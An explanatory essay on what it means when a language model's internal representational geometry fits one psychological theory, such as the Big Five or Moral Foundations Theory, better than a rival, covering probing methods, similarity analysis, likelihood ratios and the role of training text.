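# What it shows when a language model's internals fit one psychological theory better than another

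## How a psychological theory is compared with a model's internals

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can record and compare across sentences. If sentences about kindness and sentences about generosity produce similar lists, the model represents the two ideas similarly. Psychological theories of personality, morality and values describe comparable relationships in people, specifying which traits or concerns go together and which oppose one another. Researchers have recently begun to measure how closely the pattern inside a model matches the pattern a theory predicts, and they sometimes rank rival theories by the match.

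Researchers disagree about what a better match is evidence for. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models and found that five moral concerns, including care, loyalty and sanctity, correspond to separable directions inside them. They took this as "computational support for pluralist theories of morality", which hold that morality has several distinct foundations, over theories that trace it all to harm, so their conclusion is about human morality. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, assumed a well-known theory that arranges human values in a circle and tested which techniques for extracting values from a model come closest to that arrangement. They therefore counted a good fit in favour of the technique and the model. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in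 Humans and LLMs*, found that personality traits inside one model are arranged much as they are in millions of human ratings, and concluded that the structure is "latent in language", which is a claim about the model's training text.

A better fit may be evidence about the theory, about the model, or about the training text. All three readings can be true of the same result, but none implies another. A model could learn a pattern that accurately describes how people write about morality but not how they make moral judgments. It could also contain a pattern that plays no part in producing its output. Geng and colleagues list this second possibility among their limitations, noting that a matching geometry does not establish that the model uses it.

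### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) describe this activation as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the processing blocks up to and including that layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the personality study, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space.

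A scenario about loyalty contains many tokens, so researchers have to choose how to get a single activation from it. Yu and colleagues use the activation of the last token. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averages over all the tokens, and Geng and colleagues average over the tokens of the model's response. Researchers also have to choose a layer. Geng and colleagues report their main result at layer 20, where the match with human ratings peaks, although the match is significant at every layer they evaluated. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that the choice of layer, the tokenization and the way a category is defined can each materially change the measured similarities. A reported fit therefore applies to a model at a particular layer, measured with a particular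 method.

### Two ways to find a direction

To locate a concept such as fairness, researchers record the model's activations on texts that involve it and texts that do not, then look for a direction in activation space along which the concept varies.

The simpler method takes a difference of means. With A for the texts that involve the concept, B for the comparison texts, and h for an activation,

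v = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B).

Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction. In the study by Yu and colleagues, A holds short scenarios about one moral foundation, while B holds scenarios about the other foundations or about breaches of social convention. Geng and colleagues contrasted the two poles of a trait. They prompted the model to respond to everyday situations as a fictional character known for being, say, cunning, and as characters from the opposite end of the scale. They collected up to 150 responses per pole, kept those that clearly expressed the pole, and subtracted one pole's average activation from the other's. This gave them directions for 385 trait scales.

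The other method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from an activation,

s = w · h + b,

and labels the text as involving the concept when s is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores separate the labelled examples, and the weights, scaled to length one, give the direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one per moral foundation, at each of the 16 layers of a small open model, OLMo-2 1B. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one a matched neutral counterpart. That makes 64 examples for 2,049 adjustable numbers, and very many different settings of w would separate so few points. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of its data and called a direction stable only if the retrained versions stayed close to the original. Most directions in the early layers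 fell short.

The two methods give different directions from the same activations, because the difference of means ignores how widely the texts scatter within each group. An idealized probe, which statisticians call the Fisher discriminant, corrects for that scatter:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (average over A − average over B),

where Σ is the covariance within the groups. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, the group averages differed by 1 on both, and the scatter (as a variance) were 4 on the first and 1 on the second. The difference of means would point along (1, 1). The probe would point along (0.25, 1), some 31 degrees away, because the noisier dimension is less useful for telling the groups apart.

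The two directions also differ in real models. Reblitz-Richardson computed both for each moral foundation and found cosines between them of only 0.67 to 0.72, where 1 would mean the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two on detection and on steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models they tested, the best direction for detecting the concept was different from the best one for steering, and steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means. They used closed-form directions between the two extremes and caution that trained probes may behave somewhat differently.

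The comparison texts matter at least as much as the formula. Reblitz-Richardson built probes for six unrelated, non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment. When each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the six directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.013. When all six shared one pool of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53, so a shared pool can make unrelated concepts look related.

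### From directions to a fit

Once every concept has a direction, the cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity:

similarity(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A table of these values for every pair of concepts is called a similarity matrix. It summarizes the model's representational geometry, which is the pattern of distances and angles among its representations.

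Many researchers first centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each one. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Associations to Activations* that activations crowd into a narrow cone, so cosines can reflect what all the items share and hide the differences between them. Abootorabi and colleagues centre their value directions in the same way. But centring also removes whatever the concepts have in common, and because centred vectors sum to zero, their similarities cannot all be positive. This is a problem when testing a theory that all moral concerns share a single core, because centring removes the common part that the theory predicts.

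The model's matrix is compared with a second matrix, which can come from human data or from a theory. Geng and colleagues built theirs from ratings of fictional characters, which volunteers on a quiz website had made on hundreds of trait scales. Two scales count as similar if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Abootorabi and colleagues calculated theirs from a theory, placing 20 values at even steps of 18 degrees round a circle. They set the predicted similarity of two values to cos(18° × k), where k is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round. Neighbours get 0.95, values five steps apart get 0, and values on opposite sides get −1.

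The fit is then the correlation between the two matrices, computed over all pairs of concepts. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced this procedure, and neuroscientists call it by the paper's name. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains that the method is attractive because nobody has to work out which unit of a model corresponds to which patch of brain tissue. Two systems with entirely different parts each yield a matrix over the same items, and the matrices can be compared directly. A model can be compared in the same way with a theory that has no parts.

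With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 385 trait scales give 73,920. Geng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.765 over those pairs. The pairs are not independent, because moving one trait changes its similarity to all 384 others, so the ordinary significance test for a correlation does not apply. The Mantel test, which the biostatistician Nathan Mantel published in 1967, accounts for this. It randomly reorders the labels of one matrix, rows and columns together, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. In the personality study, the shuffled correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, so 0.765 is about 200 standard deviations above their mean.

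A Mantel test on one theory shows only that the match is better than an arbitrary relabelling would give. This rules out very little, because any theory that puts "friendly" near "kind" and far from "cruel" will pass. Its rivals will pass too, so the test doesn't show which of two theories is better.

The test is also weak when there are few concepts. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether six moral foundations fall into two predicted groups of three. There are only ten ways to make such a split, so the p-value could not have been below 0.10, whatever the data.

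A single correlation over all pairs can hide differences within categories. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) includes a constructed case in which two systems arrange the broad categories similarly, but the items within each category are scrambled. The correlation is 0.93 overall but −0.16 among nearest neighbours.

### The fitted linear mapping

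Studies that compare language models with brains often take another route. They fit a linear mapping from activations to recorded brain responses,

y ≈ W h + c,

where y is the response to a sentence, for instance in a brain scanner, and h is the model's activation for that sentence. The usual technique is ridge regression, which chooses the weights W to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The researchers fit W on some of the sentences, predict the responses to the rest, and score the predictions against the recordings. The result is a brain score, and neuroscientists use it to rank language models as candidate accounts of how the brain processes language.

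Scores from different papers can't be compared directly. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports the raw correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over all of a model's layers to avoid picking a favourable one afterwards. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) selects the best layer on training data and reports the share of variance explained on test data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) divides the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. Its ceiling is 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes a score of 0.5.

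The larger difference from similarity analysis is that a fitted mapping can rescale the dimensions of a model's activations. Suppose the activations vary greatly with how competent a person seems and only slightly with how warm, while human brains respond about equally to both. Similarity analysis would reveal this mismatch, but a fitted mapping can remove it by amplifying the weaker signal until the two count equally. A high brain score therefore shows that the activations contain the information needed to predict the brain responses, but not that the two geometries agree. The methods differ only in degree, because the penalty in ridge regression discourages extreme rescaling, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) showed in *Representational models* that both evaluate the same underlying statistic of the activity patterns.

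A comparison method with more freedom to adjust to the data gives higher scores, but it can be worse at distinguishing between candidates. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well several measures distinguish pairs of models from the same family from pairs of different families, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity analysis scored 0.93, and the more flexible fitted linear mapping scored 0.81. Similarity analysis is not better in general, however. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated data from a known set of features and checked which method picked out the true set over a rival. The best method depended on how the simulated responses arose from the features and on details such as the distance measure. Letting the similarity method adjust the weights of the features improved the fit for both the true set and the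 rival, but did not consistently make it easier to choose between them.

### What the theories predict

The Big Five model of personality sorts traits into five families: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Traits within a family should resemble each other and traits from different families should be close to unrelated, so the predicted matrix has five blocks. HEXACO adds a sixth family, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and greed. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) notes that both models came from studies of natural languages, based on the hypothesis that important aspects of personality show in language use. Research on how people form impressions of one another yields a simpler model, which places traits on two axes, warmth and competence, according to how friendly and how able they make someone seem. Geng and colleagues regard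 the two-axis model and the Big Five as descriptions at different levels, which would mean that they only partly compete.

Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. It predicts separate directions that fall into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect persons, and liberty belongs with them. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold social groups together. Directions should be more similar within each group than between the two. The theory of dyadic morality holds that moral judgements, however varied, largely reduce to perceived harm by one party to another. It most naturally predicts a single dominant axis, with all the moral directions pointing much the same way.

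Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle. The smaller the angle between two values, the more compatible they are. Benevolence and universalism are close together, while self-direction and conformity are on opposite sides.

These theories concern what people judge, want or perceive, and none of them mentions activations. The researcher adds the step from "distinct foundations" to "separate directions in a language model". Shah and colleagues call such a step a linking hypothesis, and point out that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis might weaken or vanish under another.

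### A worked example

Suppose two theories describe how four concepts, A, B, C and D, are related. The circle theory places them in that order around a circle, a quarter-turn apart, so it predicts a similarity of 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposites. The two-group theory puts A with B and C with D, and predicts a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. A researcher extracts a direction for each concept from a model and finds the similarities shown in the second column.

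| Pair | Observed in the model | Circle theory | Two-group theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| BC | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| DA | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| AC | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| BD | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |

A correlation measures whether two columns rise and fall together, regardless of their absolute levels, so predicting 0 for a pair with an observed similarity of 0.6 does not in itself count against the circle theory. The calculation subtracts each column's average from its entries, multiplies each observed difference by the predicted difference for the same pair, and adds up the products. The sum is 0.533 for the circle theory and 0.467 for the two-group theory. Dividing each sum by 0.581, which adjusts for the spread of the columns, gives correlations of 0.92 and 0.80.

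The circle theory fits better by 0.12. That gap might mean that the circle better describes how people's minds arrange the four concepts. It might instead reflect how people write about the concepts, or something about this model and these four directions. It might even come from the form of the two predictions, since one uses 0 and −1 where the other uses 1 and 0. The arithmetic is the same in every case, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

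### What "evidence for" means

A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false).

A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. The odds one should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

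Suppose the hypothesis is that the circle theory describes human minds better than the two-group theory does, and that a gap in the circle's favour would appear in eight studies out of ten if this were true and in two out of ten if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so someone who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1. If the gap would instead appear in eight studies out of ten either way, perhaps because authors habitually write about the four concepts as if they formed a circle, the ratio is 1. The gap is then no evidence about human minds, whether the correlation is 0.92 or 0.99.

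The same gap in fit has a different likelihood ratio for each hypothesis. The ratio could be well above 1 for the claim that the training text contains a circular pattern but near 1 for the claim about minds. Calculating it requires the probability of seeing such a fit if the hypothesis were false, which is the hardest number to obtain and can't be derived from the fit itself.

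## The case that a better fit supports the theory

Yu and colleagues treat the geometry of 14 language models as support for a theory about people. An argument of this kind needs four premises:

1. People's psychology shapes how they write, so the structure that a theory describes leaves a pattern in text.
2. A model can't predict text well without learning that pattern.
3. Nobody gave the model the theory's categories.
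4. A rival theory could have fitted better.

If people's psychology shapes what they write, and a model learns the resulting patterns from their writing, then a true theory will probably fit the model's internals well. A false theory is unlikely to fit well, provided the model had no access to the theory and a rival theory could have fit better. Under these conditions, a good fit is much more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. It also confirms the theory independently, because the model learned the same structure that psychologists found without learning it from them.

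### The lexical hypothesis

Personality psychologists have relied on a version of the first premise, called the lexical hypothesis, for over a century. In 1884 Francis Galton searched a dictionary for words expressive of character and estimated that it held about a thousand. Lewis Goldberg gave the hypothesis its best-known wording in 1981. *Surfing the OCEAN* (2024) quotes his claim that the differences between people that matter most in their daily dealings eventually become encoded in their language. On this view, psychologists who want a representative list of traits can start from a dictionary rather than their own guesses.

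*Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) describes how this worked for the Big Five. In the 1960s, Warren Norman's team narrowed a list of 18,125 English terms for describing people to about 2,800 that named stable traits. Goldberg cut these to 1,710 and later worked with a set of 540, which students used to describe themselves and others. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, then produced the Big Five.

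A lexical study takes its trait words from the dictionary and finds their structure in people's ratings. A language model learns from running text instead, so treating its fit as support for a theory requires the stronger assumption that traits which go together in people also go together in how people write. Cutler and Condon (2022) make this assumption openly in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, where they call it "the essence of the lexical hypothesis" that word meanings and judgements about behaviour have the same structure.

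One objection is that writers may link "sociable" with "talkative" because the words overlap in meaning, whether or not sociable people talk more. Saucier and Goldberg concede part of this. They hold that trait words describe observable characteristics, not underlying causes, and that everyday trait concepts are a necessary but insufficient basis for a science of personality. But they argue that personality, unlike the subject matter of chemistry or physiology, consists of socially meaningful behaviour in a species that talks, so people have reason to notice and name it. People would have little use for a vocabulary that badly misdescribed others.

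Studies of human languages only partly support the premise that language accurately records a trait structure shared by all people. Saucier and Goldberg reviewed lexical studies in English and 12 other languages and found the Big Five most clearly in English and German. Italian and Hungarian studies gave a different set of five factors, with agreeableness divided in two, while Hebrew and Philippine studies gave seven. Either language records the structure of traits imperfectly, or the structure varies from place to place, or both.

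The link between psychology and text is different for morality. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that people use language to establish, maintain and revise moral norms. If so, moral talk is part of moral life as well as a report on it. But people also use moral language to persuade others and to look good, so what they write about loyalty may differ from how they would judge a disloyal friend.

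### Whether predicting text is enough

A model that has just processed "she is generous and" should give "kind" a higher probability than "cruel". Getting such predictions right across billions of sentences requires information about which traits go together. Cutler and Condon tested whether DeBERTa, a model that fills in blanks in sentences, had learned this information. They gave it a sentence in which the speaker's close acquaintances describe the speaker's personality with one given adjective and a blank. They did this for 435 adjectives and recorded the 1,024 numbers the model computed at the blank.

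They then compared the correlations among the adjectives with those in 899 sets of human ratings. For about 75% of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, the correlation had the same sign in both. The three largest dimensions matched with scores of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 means identical, and roughly corresponded to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly.

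A mathematical objection to the premise is that training rewards a model for its predictions, and many activation geometries can yield the same predictions. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations leaves the output exactly the same if the later layers undo it, but it can change the angles between directions. Suppose a model represents two traits by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The transformation that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. A theory on which the two traits are unrelated would fit the first version better than the second, although both produce identical text.

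The reply is that training tends to produce similar geometries even though the mathematics doesn't require it. Picozzi compared ten models with different designs and found a mean correlation of 0.62 between their mid-layer activation geometries. The agreement was higher, at 0.88, for output geometry, which measures the distance between two contexts by how much the model's next-word probabilities differ between them. The model's predictions determine this geometry, so it is a safer place to look for a theory's structure. A 2024 study by Suh and colleagues came close to doing so. Geng and colleagues report that it recovered factors corresponding to the Big Five from a model's next-word probabilities for trait adjectives.

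### How the theory's categories can get in

The third premise is true in the sense that nobody annotates a model's training text with "care" or "conscientiousness". But the categories can enter through the researcher's materials. Yu and colleagues built their directions from scenarios already sorted by moral foundation, so they were bound to get one direction for each foundation. How those directions related to one another and whether they carried over to new text still depended on the model. The 385 trait scales in the personality study are less exposed to this problem, because Geng and colleagues took them from a quiz that was not organized around a theory.

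The categories can also enter through the training text, since any training set that includes Wikipedia includes articles about both the Big Five and Moral Foundations Theory. Cutler and Condon's result is partial evidence against this explanation. If DeBERTa had simply absorbed the textbook grouping, all five factors should have appeared, but only three did. That suggests the model learned from ordinary usage, though it also counts against two of the Big Five factors. Later work recovered all five from a newer model, which might have learned more about how people describe one another or more about what psychologists have written.

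### Whether a rival could have won

Shah and colleagues observe that cognitive scientists design experiments to decide between competing hypotheses, and that a model can fit the overall data well while failing on the comparisons that distinguish those hypotheses. A good fit therefore supports a theory mainly where its rivals predicted something else. The moral theories do differ in this way, since one predicts several separate directions and the other predicts a single axis of harm. The method must also be able to detect either pattern, and it can't detect the single axis if the researcher centres the directions first.

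Some personality models that look like rivals hardly compete. Saucier and Goldberg found that when researchers extract a single factor, it orders trait words from desirable to undesirable. Two factors give dynamism and social propriety, and three give broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The choice between the one-, two-, three- and five-factor models therefore depends largely on how many factors the analyst keeps. The Italian and Hungarian structure is a more serious rival to the Big Five because it has the same number of factors but sorts the traits differently, so a better fit than that structure would be stronger evidence for the Big Five.

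### Construct validity

Even if all four premises hold, researchers still have to weigh the result alongside the other evidence for the theory. Nobody can observe anxiety or conscientiousness directly, so psychologists can't check a measure of either against the thing itself. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To show that a test measures a construct, they proposed using a nomological network, the web of laws that connects the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things that people can observe. A test gains construct validity as the network's predictions come true.

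Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, which could equally mean that the test measures academic ambition. Of the two, only anxiety also explains the test's other correlations, which are 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and negligible with social class and vocational aims.

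Cronbach and Meehl argued that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour support a theory more strongly than predictions about similar ones. Each prediction relies on a largely separate part of the theory, so an alternative explanation has to account for all of them at once. A match with a language model would add to the evidence for a theory, and its value depends on how much it differs from the evidence already there.

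For the Big Five, evidence from a language model resembles evidence the theory already has. Lexical studies rely on the words people use to describe people, and a language model supplies more of those words. The model still adds something new, because people writing novels and forum posts are not filling in rating scales, so a habit of agreeing with every item on a questionnaire can't explain the match. However, any distortion in the language itself would affect both kinds of evidence. Moral Foundations Theory has more support from outside language. Yu and colleagues cite studies that tie the foundations to distinct patterns of brain activity and to behaviour outside the laboratory. They also cite evidence that people express the foundations systematically in what they write, and a language model's geometry belongs with that evidence.

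A failed prediction is harder to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment. They imagine an inkblot test that fails to show the signs that the orthodox theory of paranoia predicts in paranoid patients. The failure shows that the link between the test and the theory is unreliable, but not which of the two is at fault.

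The weak recovery of neuroticism and openness could likewise be blamed on either the theory or the model. Cutler and Condon think that their model data contain more signal than the survey ratings, and they take the result as a reason to doubt that the two factors have much content. A defender of the Big Five could answer that language models are poor at detecting traits that people feel more than they show. But anyone who would blame the model for a bad fit can't draw much support from it when the theory fits well.

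The existing networks may also be weaker than they look. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have tested their measures the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Agreement with such a measure is less secure than agreement with a well-tested one.

### Which parts of a theory a fit can reach

A psychological theory usually makes claims of several kinds, and a similarity matrix bears on only some of them.

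| Kind of claim | Big Five | Moral Foundations Theory | Can a fit support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which concepts lie close together | Warmth lies near generosity | Care lies near fairness, and loyalty near authority | Yes |
| How many dimensions there are | Five | Five, or six with liberty | In part |
| Where the dimensions come from | Inherited temperament, in some versions | Innate responses to separate evolutionary problems | Only against rivals that predict a different structure |
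| What happens inside a person | Stable traits cause behaviour, in some versions | Quick intuitions come before reasoning | No |

The matrix measures closeness, so a fit most directly supports claims about closeness. The number of dimensions is less certain. Cutler and Condon tried their adjectives in eight different sentences. On average, the first five dimensions accounted for 20.0%, 12.6%, 9.3%, 5.4% and 4.5% of the variation, with no sharp drop after the fifth to mark it as the last real one. When they replaced the 435 adjectives with a list of nearly 18,000 terms, the first three dimensions reappeared but the fourth and fifth changed. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the list of words and on where the analyst stops.

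A better fit provides little evidence about the origins of the psychological structure a theory describes. Two versions of Moral Foundations Theory could agree that there are five foundations in two groups, but one could say that natural selection produced them and the other that children learn them from their culture. If both versions predict the same text, and therefore the same similarity matrix, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however good the fit. A defender of the evolutionary version could reply that its account of origins led to the prediction of five foundations. Cronbach and Meehl would grant that a successful prediction supports every step in the reasoning that produced it. But that support doesn't favor the evolutionary account over a rival that leads to the same five foundations.

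A better fit is even weaker evidence about the mechanisms inside people. Saucier and Goldberg say that personality language concerns "phenotypes and not genotypes", meaning visible characteristics rather than their causes, and that their approach does not even assume that traits are stable. Cronbach and Meehl warn that anyone who treats factors as "real dimensions" of personality takes on a substantial burden of proof. A more modest view is that factors are a convenient frame of reference for describing people, and a language model could support the Big Five in that role. However, the model's training text pools the writing of millions of people, and a pattern in the pooled text need not exist in any one person's mind.

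### Whether any capable learner would find the same structure

Advocates can strengthen the argument by pointing to agreement among models, since any capable learner should find a structure that is really there, whatever its design. Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this claim in 2024, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. The main evidence came from captioned pictures. The researchers compared each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's representations with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's, and found that the two sets overlapped more as the models improved.

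Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. On many measures, even unrelated representations score above zero, and the score rises as the activation vectors get longer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between items, repeated the procedure, including the choice of the best match, and counted only similarity above that baseline. After the correction, the overlap in nearest neighbours remained, but the convergence in global geometry, which takes in the distances between all pairs of items, largely disappeared.

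That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting a best-match score taken over many layers can erase a real trend. In one family of models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Global convergence is the more important kind for psychological theories, because a fit computed over all pairs of concepts measures global geometry.

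How much language models agree also depends on the level of detail. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* compares 16 models on ordinary web text. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods. If traits behave like sentences, different models will agree that kindness is far from cruelty but agree much less on whether modesty is closer to sincerity or to shyness. Rival theories of personality often differ on such fine distinctions.

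Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a global measure. Untrained networks have learned nothing about people, so a high score between two models doesn't by itself show that both have discovered something. Picozzi separated the influence of the text from that of the design in an experiment with three types of network and eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair were matched for word frequencies and overall predictability. Changing the language shifted the networks' output geometry by more than 99% of the intended difference, while changing the type of network hardly affected it.

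This is good evidence that capable learners recover the structure of the language they learn from, but it does not establish that the language describes its speakers correctly. If a language systematically misdescribed people, every capable network trained on it would reproduce the misdescription.

### Whether the models are independent

Suppose a good fit in one model has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a theory. If good fits in 14 models were independent, the combined ratio would be 4^14, or about 268 million. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections that include Wikipedia, books and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If every model learned the pattern from the same text, one good fit makes the other 13 almost certain, and the combined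 ratio stays near 4. The extra models do rule out the possibility that the fit is a quirk of one design or training run.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of shared data. They trained pairs of image and language models on datasets that shared a controlled proportion of items, and repeated each comparison with several random starting points. In nearly every setting, the representations grew more alike as the overlap increased. But giving each model different documents would not make them fully independent. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, such as faces, also came out similar.

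*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models reliably grouped concepts that share a topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms in different wording. This suggests that the agreement comes more from which words occur together than from a shared grasp of meaning, though four models are too few to settle the matter.

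Defenders of convergence can answer by pointing to models trained on no common text. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares three models of the same design, one trained only on English, one on Chinese and one on French. A rotation fitted on half of the test sentences also mapped one model's representations onto another's for the other half. Shared documents could not have produced this match, although speakers of the three languages write about many of the same things and have some of the same books in translation.

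Comparisons between language and vision models provide stronger evidence. Picozzi found a correlation of 0.39 between the geometry of two language models and that of a vision model trained without any language, and 84% of the association remained after controlling for which words occur together in text. Shared wording can hardly explain this, so the similarity plausibly comes from the world itself. But a photograph can show that dogs are found near sofas much more easily than it can show that loyal people tend to respect authority. The independence from text is clearest for objects and scenes, whereas the models in the personality and morality studies all learned about people from what other people wrote.

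## The case that a better fit reflects the training text

If a model shares a structure with a psychological theory, that structure could have entered the training text in two ways. Psychologists have described their theories in papers, textbooks, questionnaires and web pages, and a model trained on these could reproduce the structure (the literature explanation). Or people who have never heard of the theory could write about one another in ways that follow the same structure (the usage explanation).

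Suppose a model represents "organized" and "punctual" similarly. It may have learned this from psychology texts that list both words under conscientiousness. In that case, the fit doesn't support the theory, because the model would contain the structure even if the theory were wrong. The model may instead have learned it from novels, biographies and job references, which tend to apply both words to the same person. The fit may then give the theory some support, because millions of writers with no interest in the theory produced the pattern, though they could all share a mistaken stereotype.

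### From minds to text to model

The two explanations correspond to two paths into the training text:

minds → ordinary usage → training text → model

minds → psychologists' studies → theory's literature → training text → model

A model's internals may fit a theory because the training text includes the theory's literature. That literature may reflect how people's minds work, since psychologists base their theories on studies of people, but it may not. Phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, left a large literature without describing anyone's mind correctly. Even when a theory rests on good studies, a fit that comes from its literature only reproduces their conclusions. Psychologists have already counted those studies in the theory's favour, so counting the fit too would count the same evidence twice.

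On both paths, the text screens off minds from the model: once the text is known, the model says nothing more about minds. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, depends on its training text T, its design and some random numbers. The design and the random numbers don't depend on how people's traits are organized. For someone who knew the whole text, the probability of the model having a particular geometry G would therefore be the same whether or not the theory was true:

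P(G | T, theory true) = P(G | T, theory false).

By Bayes' rule, seeing the geometry would then leave that person's belief in the theory unchanged:

P(theory true | T, G) = P(theory true | T).

Similarly, the average of a set of survey answers is informative about the people surveyed, but it adds nothing for someone who already has all the answers.

Nobody knows everything in a training set of hundreds of billions of words. A model can reveal patterns in the text that no reader could find, and learning about those patterns can reasonably change a researcher's confidence in a theory. But the model adds no information about minds beyond what the text contains, so it can't support the theory more strongly than the text would.

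Human ratings are an exception because they influence the model without being part of the original text. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often ask people to compare its answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences, and adjust the first model towards answers that score well. This matters for the personality study by Geng and colleagues because the model they used had been tuned to follow instructions.

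The ratings may still contribute little to a fit. Raters choose the better answer, and their choices may reveal something about their moral judgements but very little about whether sociable people are also talkative. Reward models also usually start as language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested them with published word lists, including one that covers the five moral foundations, and traced biases in their values to the text-prediction stage. If the ratings do contribute to a fit, it should be weaker in the base model, which can be checked before crediting the raters.

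### How much a fit should change belief

Suppose a researcher gives a theory a probability of 0.5 and expects a good fit with probability 0.8 if the theory is true. If it is false, a good fit still has probability 0.6, because the theory's literature is in the training text and produces the fit anyway. After seeing a good fit, the researcher should believe the theory with probability

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

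Now suppose that removing the literature lowers the 0.6 to 0.2. The same fit would raise the probability to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

The likelihood ratio rises from 1.33 to 4 only because the same fit is now less likely if the theory is false.

When the training text includes the literature, a poor fit is more informative than a good one. A poor fit lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.33, while a good fit raises it only to 0.57. The weak neuroticism and openness factors that Cutler and Condon found are therefore more informative than they first appear.

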